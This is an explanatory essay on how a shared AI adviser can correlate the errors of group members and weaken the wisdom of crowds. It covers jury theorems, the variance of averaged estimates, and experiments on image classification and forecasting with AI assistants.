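# How an AI adviser can preserve the independence of group judgments

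## Why independent judgments make groups accurate, and what a shared adviser does to them

A group judgment is a single answer formed from the separate judgments of a group's members, whether by majority vote, average, median or verdict. It is often more accurate than most of the members' own judgments, because people make different mistakes that partly cancel. Scholars have studied this effect, popularly called the wisdom of crowds, since the eighteenth century. Many members of a group can now consult the same AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT that answers questions in ordinary language, before they judge. Their mistakes may then become more alike and cancel less.

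The 101 members of a housing cooperative vote on whether a builder's bid will cover the cost of a new roof. A manager averages 25 analysts' forecasts of next year's sales. Three researchers review a paper for a journal, and the editor goes with the majority. Twelve jurors decide whether a partial fingerprint ties the defendant to a burglary. In each group, the members might all consult the same AI assistant the evening before, without talking to one another, and give its answer some weight. If the assistant is right more often than the typical member, each of them has a good reason to listen and will probably judge better for it, but the group as a whole may not.

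Judgments are independent when knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's. Error correlation measures how far two judges err in the same direction on the same questions, on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means their errors are unrelated. A shared adviser is one source, here an AI model, that many members of a group consult before judging. Errors can be defined only if there is a right answer. The roof will have a definite cost, but whether a paper deserves publication is less clear-cut, and the theory applies to such a case only as far as the group can say what a correct decision would be.

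### Majority votes

The oldest result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority between two options, one right and one wrong. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. Similarly, a coin that slightly favours heads is more likely to land heads on most tosses the more often it is tossed. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

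The cooperative's secret ballot does not secure the independence condition. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that a secret ballot does. The ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the votes can still share a cause. Two jurors who heard the same lying witness, or sat in the same hot, noisy room, will tend to be wrong together. An assistant that all the members consulted is also a common cause, and because they consulted it in private, the group may not notice its influence.

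Voting theorists have a standard model for such a cause. An "opinion leader", who casts no vote, forms a view; each voter copies that view with probability π and otherwise votes on their own judgment. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, traces the model to Boland, Proschan and Tong and translates π into ordinary statistics. When the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². (Two votes are linked through the leader only if both voters copy, which happens with probability π times π.)

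Even a small correlation between votes can make a majority much less accurate. Suppose each of the 101 voters copies a leader with probability π = 0.3, and that the leader, like the voters, is right 60% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, and the correlation between two votes is only 0.09. But when the leader is wrong, each voter's chance of being right drops to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the majority is right only about 5% of the time. Over all questions, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to about 62%. When the leader is wrong, each voter is still more likely to be right than wrong only if π is below one sixth, which means a correlation below about 0.03. Above that threshold, a very large electorate is right only about as often as its leader.

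An AI model would presumably be a better leader than that. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and the voters still copy it three times in ten. Each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, but the accuracy of the majority of 101 falls from 98% to just over 90%, because the majority fails on nearly every question where the model fails. With three voters, such as the journal's reviewers, copying the same model equally often raises the majority's accuracy from 65% to 77%. Three people cancel few of one another's errors even when they judge independently, so they lose little of that benefit by copying.

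A common influence therefore does not necessarily do harm. Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of an opinion leader does not easily settle whether people's judgments are independent. In the extreme case, an adviser that was never wrong would create no correlated errors, however many people copied it, because it would have no errors to pass on.

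When advisers make errors, correlation has its largest effect on the worst outcome, in which everybody is wrong at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. This rises to about once in 2,000 when the hidden variables that determine each adviser's success have a correlation of 0.2, and about once in 70 when the correlation is 0.5, so it would be a serious mistake to treat unanimity as near-proof.

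Shared evidence also causes errors that a check on individual accuracy would miss. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) models ideal reasoners who never communicate. Each watches a stream of evidence, partly common to all and partly private, until they are sure enough to decide. A randomly chosen member is as accurate as someone working alone, whatever the share of common evidence. The first to decide are less accurate, because misleading common evidence often prompted their decisions, and taking a majority of the early deciders recovers only a little of the lost accuracy.

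### Averages and the effective number of judges

The sales forecast calls for an average instead of a vote, and here the arithmetic is simpler. Let n people each miss the truth by an error with variance σ², and let r be the error correlation between any two of them. If nobody leans systematically high or low, the expected squared error of their average is

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0 this is σ²/n, so 25 people have one twenty-fifth of the squared error of one. With r = 1 it is σ², and the other 24 might as well have stayed at home. Between those ends, the group is worth as many independent judges as

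n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.1, 25 people count as about 7 independent people, and 1,000 count as just under 10. No group can count as more than 10, because the formula levels off at 1/r.

Asking several different assistants helps less than one might hope, because their errors are correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average error correlation of about 0.77 among forecasts from three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports 82.93% accuracy for a majority vote of three models that were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

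People can also lean the same way before any advice arrives. If all 25 analysts are too hopeful about a new product, the average of their forecasts will be too hopeful as well. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, writes the expected squared error of a crowd as

B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov,

where B is the average bias, Var the average variance of individual errors and Cov the average covariance between them. Only the middle term shrinks to nothing as the group grows. The bias, an error that the members have in common from the start, stays at full size however many people join. This is the shared human bias, and it turns out to decide a good deal.

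Page is better known for an identity that needs no assumptions about probability at all. For any set of estimates of one quantity,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates.

Suppose three people guess 90, 110 and 130 when the true value is 100. Their average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 367. The variance of the guesses around 110 is 267, and 367 − 267 = 100. If all three then hear the figure 110 from an adviser and adopt it, the average individual squared error drops from 367 to 100 and the variance drops to zero. The third person's guess is now more accurate and the other two are as accurate as before, but a manager who averages the three guesses still gets 110, with a squared error of 100.

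People tend to read too much into this equation. The LessWrong essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* argues against the idea that it teaches modesty about one's own opinions. The equation is an algebraic identity, and it doesn't imply that a group should cultivate disagreement for its own sake. Adding random noise to everyone's guesses raises their variance, but it also raises individual error, and the average guess gets no more accurate.

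### When people see one another's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how shared information affects a group's estimates. They recruited 144 students at ETH Zürich and ran 12 sessions of 12 students each. Each student sat in a closed cubicle and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in the country in 2006, estimating each answer five times in a row. For two questions, the students learned nothing about the others' answers. For another two, they saw the group's average from the previous round, and for the last two, everyone's estimates from all earlier rounds. Students earned money for estimates within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, so nobody gained by conforming.

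Many students got the order of magnitude wrong, and a few enormous guesses raised the ordinary average to 838 murders, when the true figure was 198. The researchers therefore worked with logarithms, which amounts to using the geometric mean, and got 174.

When the students received information about others' estimates, their own estimates converged strongly, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues scored each set of 12 estimates from 6, when the truth lay between the two middle ones, down to 0, when it lay outside all of them. Information about others lowered the score by about one point. The students also became more confident. An official who consulted such a panel would see confident experts in close agreement, but would have less reason to believe them than before they shared information.

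The experiment shows somewhat less than its title suggests, because the group's error did not rise. It fell slightly, mostly where students saw the average. The researchers attributed this to an accident of the design, since the displayed average was usually too high and the geometric mean too low, so seeing the average pulled the geometric mean towards the truth. Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that the students' individual estimates had improved. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this and cited Page's identity, which implies that individual error must fall if the group's error stays constant while the variance shrinks. Both were right about the data. Farrell's measure is appropriate when each person will act on their own estimate, and Lorenz and Rauhut's when somebody will combine the estimates or treat their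 agreement as evidence.

Later work found that the effect of social influence on accuracy depends on how that influence is distributed. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to networks of 40 or to a control group. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in others one central person had far more influence than the rest. The study found that groups with equal contacts became reliably more accurate as they exchanged estimates, while centralised groups were more likely to become less accurate. A shared AI adviser resembles the central person, except that it is outside the group and does not revise its answer in response to the members.

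But even the centralised arrangement can help. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups. Concentrated influence made the group's average worse when the first estimates followed a bell curve, but better when a few estimates were wildly high, as with the Swiss murders. With such estimates, a plain average depends mostly on the few worst guesses, and the influential person is unlikely to have made one of them. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had similarly concluded from a model that whether influence helps in general is an "ill-defined" question until one knows how diverse and how accurate the group was at the start.

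### Twenty-five people and one adviser

Suppose each of the 25 analysts in the office makes a forecast with an error variance of 100 (a typical miss of 10 units), and their errors are independent. The assistant gives them all the same figure, which is unbiased and has an error variance of 25 (a typical miss of 5 units). Its error is unrelated to theirs.

The weight on advice, w, is how far an analyst moves towards the adviser's figure, as a fraction of the gap between that figure and the analyst's own first estimate. An analyst who first estimates 80, hears 100 from the adviser and settles on 95 has moved three quarters of the way, so w = 0.75. An analyst who ignores the adviser has w = 0, and one who adopts its answer has w = 1. Each final forecast is (1 − w) times the analyst's own estimate plus w times the adviser's.

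Write b for the shared human bias. The expected squared error of one analyst is then

(1 − w)²(100 + b²) + 25w²,

and that of the group's average is

(1 − w)²(100/25 + b²) + 25w².

Averaging divides the analysts' own variance by 25 but leaves the adviser's term, 25w², unchanged, because the adviser's error is the same in every forecast.

When b = 0, an analyst's own forecast is most accurate with w at 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, which cuts the individual error from 100 to 20. If all 25 analysts use this weight, the group's error rises from 4 without an adviser to 0.04 × 4 + 16 = 16.16. Any two analysts' errors now correlate at 0.8, so the 25 of them count as about 1.2 independent judges. The best weight for the group is 4/(4 + 25), about 0.14, which lowers the group's error to 3.45 but leaves each analyst's own error at about 75.

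| Weight on advice | Error of one analyst, no shared bias | Error of the group, no shared bias | Error of the group, shared bias of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.14 | 74.5 | 3.45 | 30.1 |
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 7.25 | 16.3 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16.16 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each analyst has weighed the advice correctly for their own forecast, and the loss appears only when the manager averages the forecasts. If the analysts had written down their own estimates before asking the assistant, the manager could have averaged those instead and kept the error to 4.

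The result is different in the last column, where all 25 analysts are too optimistic by 6 units. The group's error without advice is 4 + 36 = 40, and nearly all of it is bias, which averaging cannot remove. The same advice at the same weight of 0.8 cuts the error to 17.6. The forecasts are just as correlated as before, but the group loses little by giving up its independence, because independence is useful only for improving accuracy and was not improving it much here.

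If a group has no shared bias and gives the adviser a weight of 0.8, the advice helps when the group has five or fewer people, makes no difference when it has six, and does harm when it has more. At the same weight, the advice starts to help a group of 25 once their shared bias exceeds about 3.6 units. It would also help 25 people with no shared bias if the adviser's error variance were below 6, instead of the 25 in the example.

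All this assumes that the adviser does not share the group's bias, but that may not be true. Some evidence supports the assumption. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites recent findings that people's decisions tend to correlate more with other people's than with a machine's. But AI models learn from human writing, and an assistant that had picked up the analysts' optimism would not correct it. If its estimates also averaged 6 units too high, following it at 0.8 would raise the group's error from 40 to about 52.

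## A 2021 study of AI advice and crowd accuracy

The 25 analysts are invented, but an early experiment on AI advice found a similar conflict between individual and group accuracy among real people. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs*, combined an analytical model, experiments and a simulation. They concluded that taking an AI's advice makes people more accurate and more alike, and that groups of such people are "far less effective" than groups without AI. The title refers to the Borg of *Star Trek*, cyborgs who each perform well but have no individuality.

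### The experiment

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta describe the set-up in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, the online appendix to a later reanalysis. On one day in August 2019, 458 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, sorted the same 100 photographs, such as one of a small black dog, into ten classes. Each class came with its name and 13 example pictures. Participants earned five cents per correct answer, and the job took most of an hour.

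The researchers split the participants at random. One group of 146 worked alone. Another 160 saw the class that Inception v3, an image classifier, recommended for each photograph. The remaining 152 saw the recommendation and the AI's confidence in it. The AI was right on 77 of the 100 photographs. On average, people working alone got about 68% right, and people who saw only the recommendation got about 80%, slightly more than the AI.

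On the other 23 photographs, only the people could be right. Fügener and colleagues use "unique human knowledge" to mean what people know and the AI does not. When the right answers are available, it can be measured simply as the share of the AI's errors on which a person is correct. Advice reduces this share because nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. A participant who would have recognised the dog sees the wrong breed recommended and switches. The participant gets a few photographs wrong this way but gains more from good advice on the other 77, so individual accuracy rises while unique human knowledge falls, as the 2021 study found.

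The reanalysis includes a small model of this trade-off. Let p be the AI's chance of being right on a question and h the person's chance when working alone. Let c be the chance that correct advice wins over someone who would have been wrong, and d the chance that incorrect advice misleads someone who would have been right. The advised person is then right with probability

p × (h + c(1 − h)) + (1 − p) × h(1 − d).

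The second term is the unique human knowledge that survives the advice. Comparing the whole expression with h shows that advice helps the individual whenever

[p/(1 − p)] ÷ [h/(1 − h)] > d/c.

The condition for a group is stricter. Suppose 11 people vote between two options, each is right 70% of the time alone, c is 0.5 and d is 0.4. Correct advice raises each person's accuracy to 85%, and incorrect advice lowers it to 42%. If the AI is right 77% of the time, each person's accuracy rises to about 75% overall. But without advice, the majority is right 92% of the time. Correct advice can add less than 8 points to that, while incorrect advice cuts it to 29%. Overall, the majority's accuracy falls to 84%.

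### How the simulated crowds performed

The participants never met or voted together. To simulate a group of ten unaided people, the researchers drew ten participants at random from those who had worked alone and calculated the group's accuracy on each photograph. They did the same with the advised participants, for every group size from one to ten. For each size, the reanalysis fitted a straight line relating the group's accuracy on a photograph to the AI's certainty about it.

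The table gives estimates from those lines, assuming an average AI certainty of about 76%. They are accurate to within about a percentage point. The last column gives the certainty at which the lines for advised and unaided groups cross.

| People in the group | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with advice | Advice helps when the AI's certainty is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 80% | 47% |
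| 3 | 76% | 83% | 61% |
| 5 | 82% | 83% | 75% |
| 7 | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| 10 | 86% | 83% | 81% |

Increasing a group from one person to ten raises its accuracy by about 18 points without advice, but by only about 3 points with it. Advised groups are more accurate than unaided ones until they have about six members, and less accurate after that. Even at ten members, unaided groups lead by only about 3 points, so "far less effective" seems too strong for groups of this size.

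The effect on hard photographs was much larger than the average. Where the AI was 40% certain, the lines imply that ten unaided people were right about 81% of the time and ten advised people about 53%. Where it was 95% certain, they imply 89% for the unaided group and 99% for the advised group. A group that will mostly face easy questions may lose nothing by taking the advice, though such questions hardly require a group.

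Participants who saw the AI's certainty relied less on incorrect advice than those who saw only a recommendation, but they also relied slightly less on correct advice and were individually no more accurate. Fügener and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from showing the certainty. Yet their fitted lines imply that groups of five or ten such people would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 82% for five unaided people and about 86% for ten. If that estimate is right, showing the certainty removed the harm to the group, and testing individuals alone would not have revealed this.

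### Personalised advice

The 2021 study proposes personalising the advice as a remedy. Alok Gupta, one of its authors, explains the idea in *Smarts, Artificial and Human*, an article in Discovery at Carlson, from the University of Minnesota's business school. The system observes a person's decisions, works out where its advice falls short for that person, and sets a level of advice that makes the person and the system together as accurate as possible while preserving the person's individuality. According to Fügener and colleagues, such interventions performed well for both individuals and crowds.

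Such a system would have to estimate the quantities in the inequality above. If the AI is right about a kind of photograph 60% of the time and a particular user is right 75% of the time, their odds of being right are 1.5 and 3, a ratio of 0.5. Advice then helps this user only if incorrect advice sways them less than half as readily as correct advice does. A user who is right only half the time on the same photographs would gain even if correct and incorrect advice swayed them equally.

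But advice that is ideal for each user can still make the group less accurate. In the table, one person gains from advice once the AI's certainty passes 47%, while a group of ten gains only above 81%. A system that maximised individual accuracy would therefore make the group of ten less accurate on every photograph where its certainty fell between those two figures.

Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta (2022), in *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making*, therefore added the size of the crowd to the calculation. In their model, the harm from incorrect advice grows relative to the benefit of correct advice as the crowd gets larger, so the system should withhold more advice from larger crowds. This adjustment increased the crowd's accuracy in an experiment in which people classified images. To make it, an assistant would need information about whether its user's answer will go into a vote and roughly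 how many others are voting, which a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't have.

Giving advice less often also seems to make people use it better. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) compared constant advice with advice given about a third of the time, when an algorithm predicted that it would improve on the person's first assessment of a risk. People responded more strongly to the selective advice than to constant advice, and with constant advice they often failed to notice when it was most useful. Features unique to human assessments almost completely disappeared under constant advice but survived when advice was selective.

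Another solution is to divide the questions between the AI and people. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, calculated the best use of 100 human judgments on the 100 photographs. The AI would judge the 64 easiest alone, one person advised by the AI would judge each of the next 16, and several unaided people would judge each of the 20 hardest. This arrangement was about 88% accurate, compared with about 80% when one advised person judged each photograph. It keeps people independent on the hardest photographs, where their independence is most valuable. It would not suit a jury or an election, where everyone must judge the same question.

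### How far the result extends

The crowds were simulated, but this is a smaller weakness than it may appear. The answers came from real people who judged in private, and a secret ballot also combines private answers. The simulation cannot represent groups that discuss a question before deciding, because discussion might expose the AI's mistakes or spread them further.

A bigger limitation is that the adviser, Inception v3, gave everyone the same label from a fixed list, without reasons, and nobody could question it. A conversational assistant can explain its answers, which might help users spot a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive. It may also answer different users differently. The experiment cannot show which of these effects would be larger.

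The result also depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the people. In one subset of the reanalyzed data, the AI was about 8 points less accurate than a single unaided person. Its advice still raised individual accuracy by about 2 points, but the lines imply that it cut the accuracy of a group of ten from about 96% to about 85%. In another subset, the AI was about 26 points more accurate than one person, and its advice raised the accuracy of a group of ten from roughly 76% to roughly 83%. The 2021 finding therefore applies to an AI somewhat better than one person and worse than ten people together, rather than to AI advice in general, and newer models will often be more accurate than that.

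When an AI is much more accurate than people, adding their judgments to its own can make predictions worse. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a study in which combined human and AI judgments were less accurate than the AI's alone. The researcher Felipe Csaszar attributed this to errors the humans introduced.

People's ability to tell good advice from bad also matters. In the part of the photograph data where they did this well, ten advised people had about the same estimated accuracy as ten unaided people. Where they did it badly, the advised group's estimated accuracy was about 4 points lower.

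Purdue University's *Beware the Borgs* (2025) summarises a later lecture in which Gupta made a broader claim, that over-reliance on AI makes thinking more uniform and undermines innovation. An experiment in sorting photographs is little evidence for this, though it may be true.

### Later measurements of groups

Some of the best evidence that the effect occurs outside the laboratory comes from a study that didn't involve AI. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang tracked how much public information users of Estimize, a website for forecasting companies' earnings, viewed before making each forecast. Users who viewed more put less weight on their own private information. Their individual forecasts improved, but the consensus forecast got worse because it left out useful private information. A shared AI adviser could plausibly have the same effect, since everybody can also see its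 answer.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* tested AI-assisted forecasters in three laboratory experiments. It addresses the 25 analysts' problem, in which the AI's opinion counts for too much in the average. The proposed correction compares the crowd's average forecasts before and after advice. It then moves the later average towards the earlier one when people have given the AI too much weight, or away from it when they have given the AI too little. For the 25 analysts with no shared bias, the best correction would move the average a little over four fifths of the way back to its value before advice. In the experiments, the corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the assisted crowd, the unassisted crowd and the AI alone, and in many cases more accurate.

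Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Enhancement Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Group Decision-Making* that AI assistance improved group decision-making, including the group's consensus and confidence. They used a model, simulations and behavioural experiments. The gains in consensus and confidence are hard to interpret, because the Swiss students showed both without becoming significantly more accurate.

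*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) compared people who received a decision aid from the experimenters with people who chose their own. They were predicting an inflation figure that turned out to be 6.8%. The average prediction was 8.66% among people who were given an aid, 7.97% in the single-choice condition, and 7.80% in the multiple-choice condition, with squared errors of 3.47, 1.38, and 1.01. The group error fell largely because people who chose their own aids became more accurate individually, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the value of diverse sources than it first appears.

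In *Effective but untrustworthy*, a 2025 paper for the Cognitive Science Society, Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa measured only individuals, but their experiment bears on shared human bias. They asked 512 people in Japan to judge whether more than half of a speckled image was dark, as a stand-in for diagnosing a diseased cell. Most participants overestimated the dark area. On the difficult images, participants were right about 76% of the time when they saw an accurate AI's verdicts, and about 74% of the time when the AI had a moderate bias in the opposite direction to theirs. With an AI that shared their bias, accuracy fell from about 70% to about 62%.

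Participants also tended to trust an AI more when its bias matched their own. A group that chose the AI it trusted most might therefore pick one that reinforced its shared bias.

None of these experiments settles how a conversational assistant affects a group. *AI-augmented predictions* tested one with human forecasters and did not consistently find that it made the crowd less accurate.

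## Forecasting with an AI assistant

Forecasting is a good way to test how an AI adviser affects a group's judgments. Each question eventually gets a clear answer that neither the people nor the AI could have looked up beforehand. Companies, governments and public websites already combine many people's forecasts into one, so a loss of independence would have practical consequences.

### An experiment from November 2023

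*AI-augmented predictions* describes an experiment that Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and three colleagues ran on 21 November 2023. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which is now very old. It had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023. But people could converse with it freely, unlike the participants who saw a fixed label beside each photograph.

The researchers recruited 991 participants online and asked them to forecast six numbers for the end of December, including the closing value of an American stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, the price of a dollar in roubles, and Bitcoin's "hash rate", which measures the computing power behind the currency. Participants could enter any number.

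The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three assistants. The first was GPT-4-Turbo, told to act as a "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It was told to start from base rates, or how often similar things had happened before, and to give a range with its best estimate. The second was the same model, told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. The control group got DaVinci-003, a weaker model told to give no forecasts. Everyone had to send at least one message and could then use the assistant as much as they wished.

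When the researchers put the six questions directly to the two GPT-4-Turbo assistants, the good one was closer to the truth on all six, with errors of 4% to 55%. The biased one always overestimated, by 13% to 471%.

To compare errors across questions, the researchers trimmed extreme values and divided each error by the control group's standard deviation on that question. Lower numbers in the table are better.

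| | Control | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Error of the group medians, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average individual error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error of the group medians, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Individual error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group and 28% lower with the biased one. Across all six questions combined, the group with the biased assistant also had the most accurate medians, but its medians were the least accurate when the Bitcoin question was excluded.

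The Bitcoin question alone could reverse the result because the errors on it were so large. The averages in the table imply a group error on that question of about 2.6 for both the control group and the group with the good assistant, and about 1.1 for the group with the biased assistant. Spread over six questions, that difference of 1.5 lowers the last group's average error by 0.25, which more than offsets its larger errors on the other five.

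Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. In the unit the question asked for, the hash rate was in the hundreds of millions, while a bitcoin cost about 40,000 dollars, so anyone who entered the price was off by nearly 100% of the true value. People with the biased assistant were less than half as likely to give a number that could have been the price, and their median forecast was five orders of magnitude higher. A median can stay accurate when a minority of people are confused, but it fails suddenly once they become a majority. The researchers were not sure why the biased assistant's users avoided the mistake. They may simply have benefited from its tendency to give high numbers.

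The other five questions fit the theory better. People with the biased assistant were individually about 29% more accurate than people in the control group, yet the error of their medians was nearly twice as large. Every answer the biased assistant gave was too high, so it would have pushed many people in the same direction. The good assistant improved individual accuracy without reducing the group's accuracy.

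This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers dropped the Bitcoin question only after seeing the results, and five or six questions are far too few to measure an effect on groups. Their description also leaves some doubt about whether they calculated the error of each median forecast or the median of the individual errors. If they used the median of the individual errors, the figures describe a typical member instead of the group. Because the control group also had a chatbot, the experiment includes no comparison with people working without one. Schoenegger and his colleagues remained "largely agnostic" about the effect on groups, which seems right.

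### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Everyone in the two advised groups consulted GPT-4-Turbo. Members of a real group might use assistants from different companies, but Spiro found an error correlation of 0.77, which suggests that this would help them little.

The figure comes from 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025 on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the text of each question and asked for a single probability. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but leaving out the 27% of questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the average.

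The problem comes from how Spiro defines error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The same outcome is subtracted from every forecast of a question, so every forecast above 0 is too high if the event doesn't happen, and every forecast below 1 is too low if it does.

Imagine two people in separate rooms who know nothing about the questions and make up probabilities. Their numbers vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. The variance of the forecasts is 0.04 and that of the outcomes is 0.25, so each person's errors have a variance of 0.29. The covariance between their errors is 0.25, because the outcome is all they have in common. The error correlation is then

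0.25 / 0.29 ≈ 0.86,

which is higher than the correlation between the AI models.

Knowledge lowers this number but doesn't bring it to zero. Suppose that two equally accurate forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 70% happen 70% of the time, and that they use completely separate information. Their error correlation is then

Brier score / variance of the outcomes.

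The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, and lower is better. Spiro's three models scored 0.161, 0.182 and 0.183, an average of about 0.175. If outcomes were evenly split, forecasters this accurate would show a correlation of about 0.70 even if they shared nothing but the questions. The comparison is rough, since the models were not well calibrated and the real outcomes may not have split evenly. Still, most of the 0.77 correlation could arise without any shared flaw.

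The range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters is therefore a poor comparison. Spiro took it from earlier literature and did not calculate it for people answering these 568 questions. The human correlation on these questions would probably be much higher than 0.3.

The 0.77 still correctly predicts how little averaging the three models' forecasts improves their Brier score, because averaging cannot remove the uncertainty about whether an event will happen. This does not imply Spiro's description of the three models as "a single oracle with noise".

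The same study contains better evidence of a shared flaw. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A correlation coefficient does not capture this bias, because it subtracts each forecaster's average error. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, found the same tendency in twelve older models, whose average forecast on 31 questions was significantly above 50% although the outcomes split almost evenly. People who relied on any of these models would have leaned towards "yes" together, and switching to another company's model would not have corrected the bias.

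Scoring each answer as right or wrong avoids the shared outcome but creates a similar problem, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two collections of multiple-choice questions, one answered by 72 models and the other by 451. Earlier studies had found that models agreed far more than their accuracy would predict. Once Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

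But that correction can also hide real dependence. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models, because a question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks just difficult until some other model gets it right. There is no neutral baseline for how much agreement independent models should show, so a single correlation can't show how alike they are.

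People who ask the same model separately will not always get the same answer, which might preserve a little independence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Question difficulty will have inflated that correlation. But a simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy. This result doesn't depend on the correlation estimate, and it suggests that the small differences between one model's answers are of little use.

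*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions with one another, without regard to the outcomes. The researchers work for Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems. All five models had access to the same research notes. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 differed more, and so did a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting.

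They then tried all 101 possible mixtures of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 and choosing the best remaining mixture lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro instead lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because other models could take its place. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, so it was valuable mainly because its forecasts differed from the other models'.

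These gains are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the mixtures on the same questions, which inflates the best mixture's score. Two models may also agree because both are right, so agreement between forecasts does not necessarily mean shared error. But having half a group use GPT-5 and the other half Gemini 3 Pro probably won't keep the group's judgments diverse.

### Did ChatGPT change a human crowd's forecasts?

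Correlated models harm a human group only if people take their advice. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast on each question before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023.

The crowd had moved towards the AI models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20, p = 0.007). But it had also moved towards the truth, as crowds usually do when news comes in, and this could explain some of the correlation because the models' forecasts were informative about the truth too. In a regression that controlled for movement towards the truth, the crowd had closed only 0.023 of the gap between its earlier forecast and the models', which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). This coefficient is roughly the crowd's overall weight on advice, w. Its 95% confidence interval ran from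 -0.027 to 0.073, so the data are compatible with no influence or with a weight of up to about 7%.

A study of this size would have detected an effect of 0.023 only about 23% of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect it reliably, but the study's standard error implies a number closer to 1,300.

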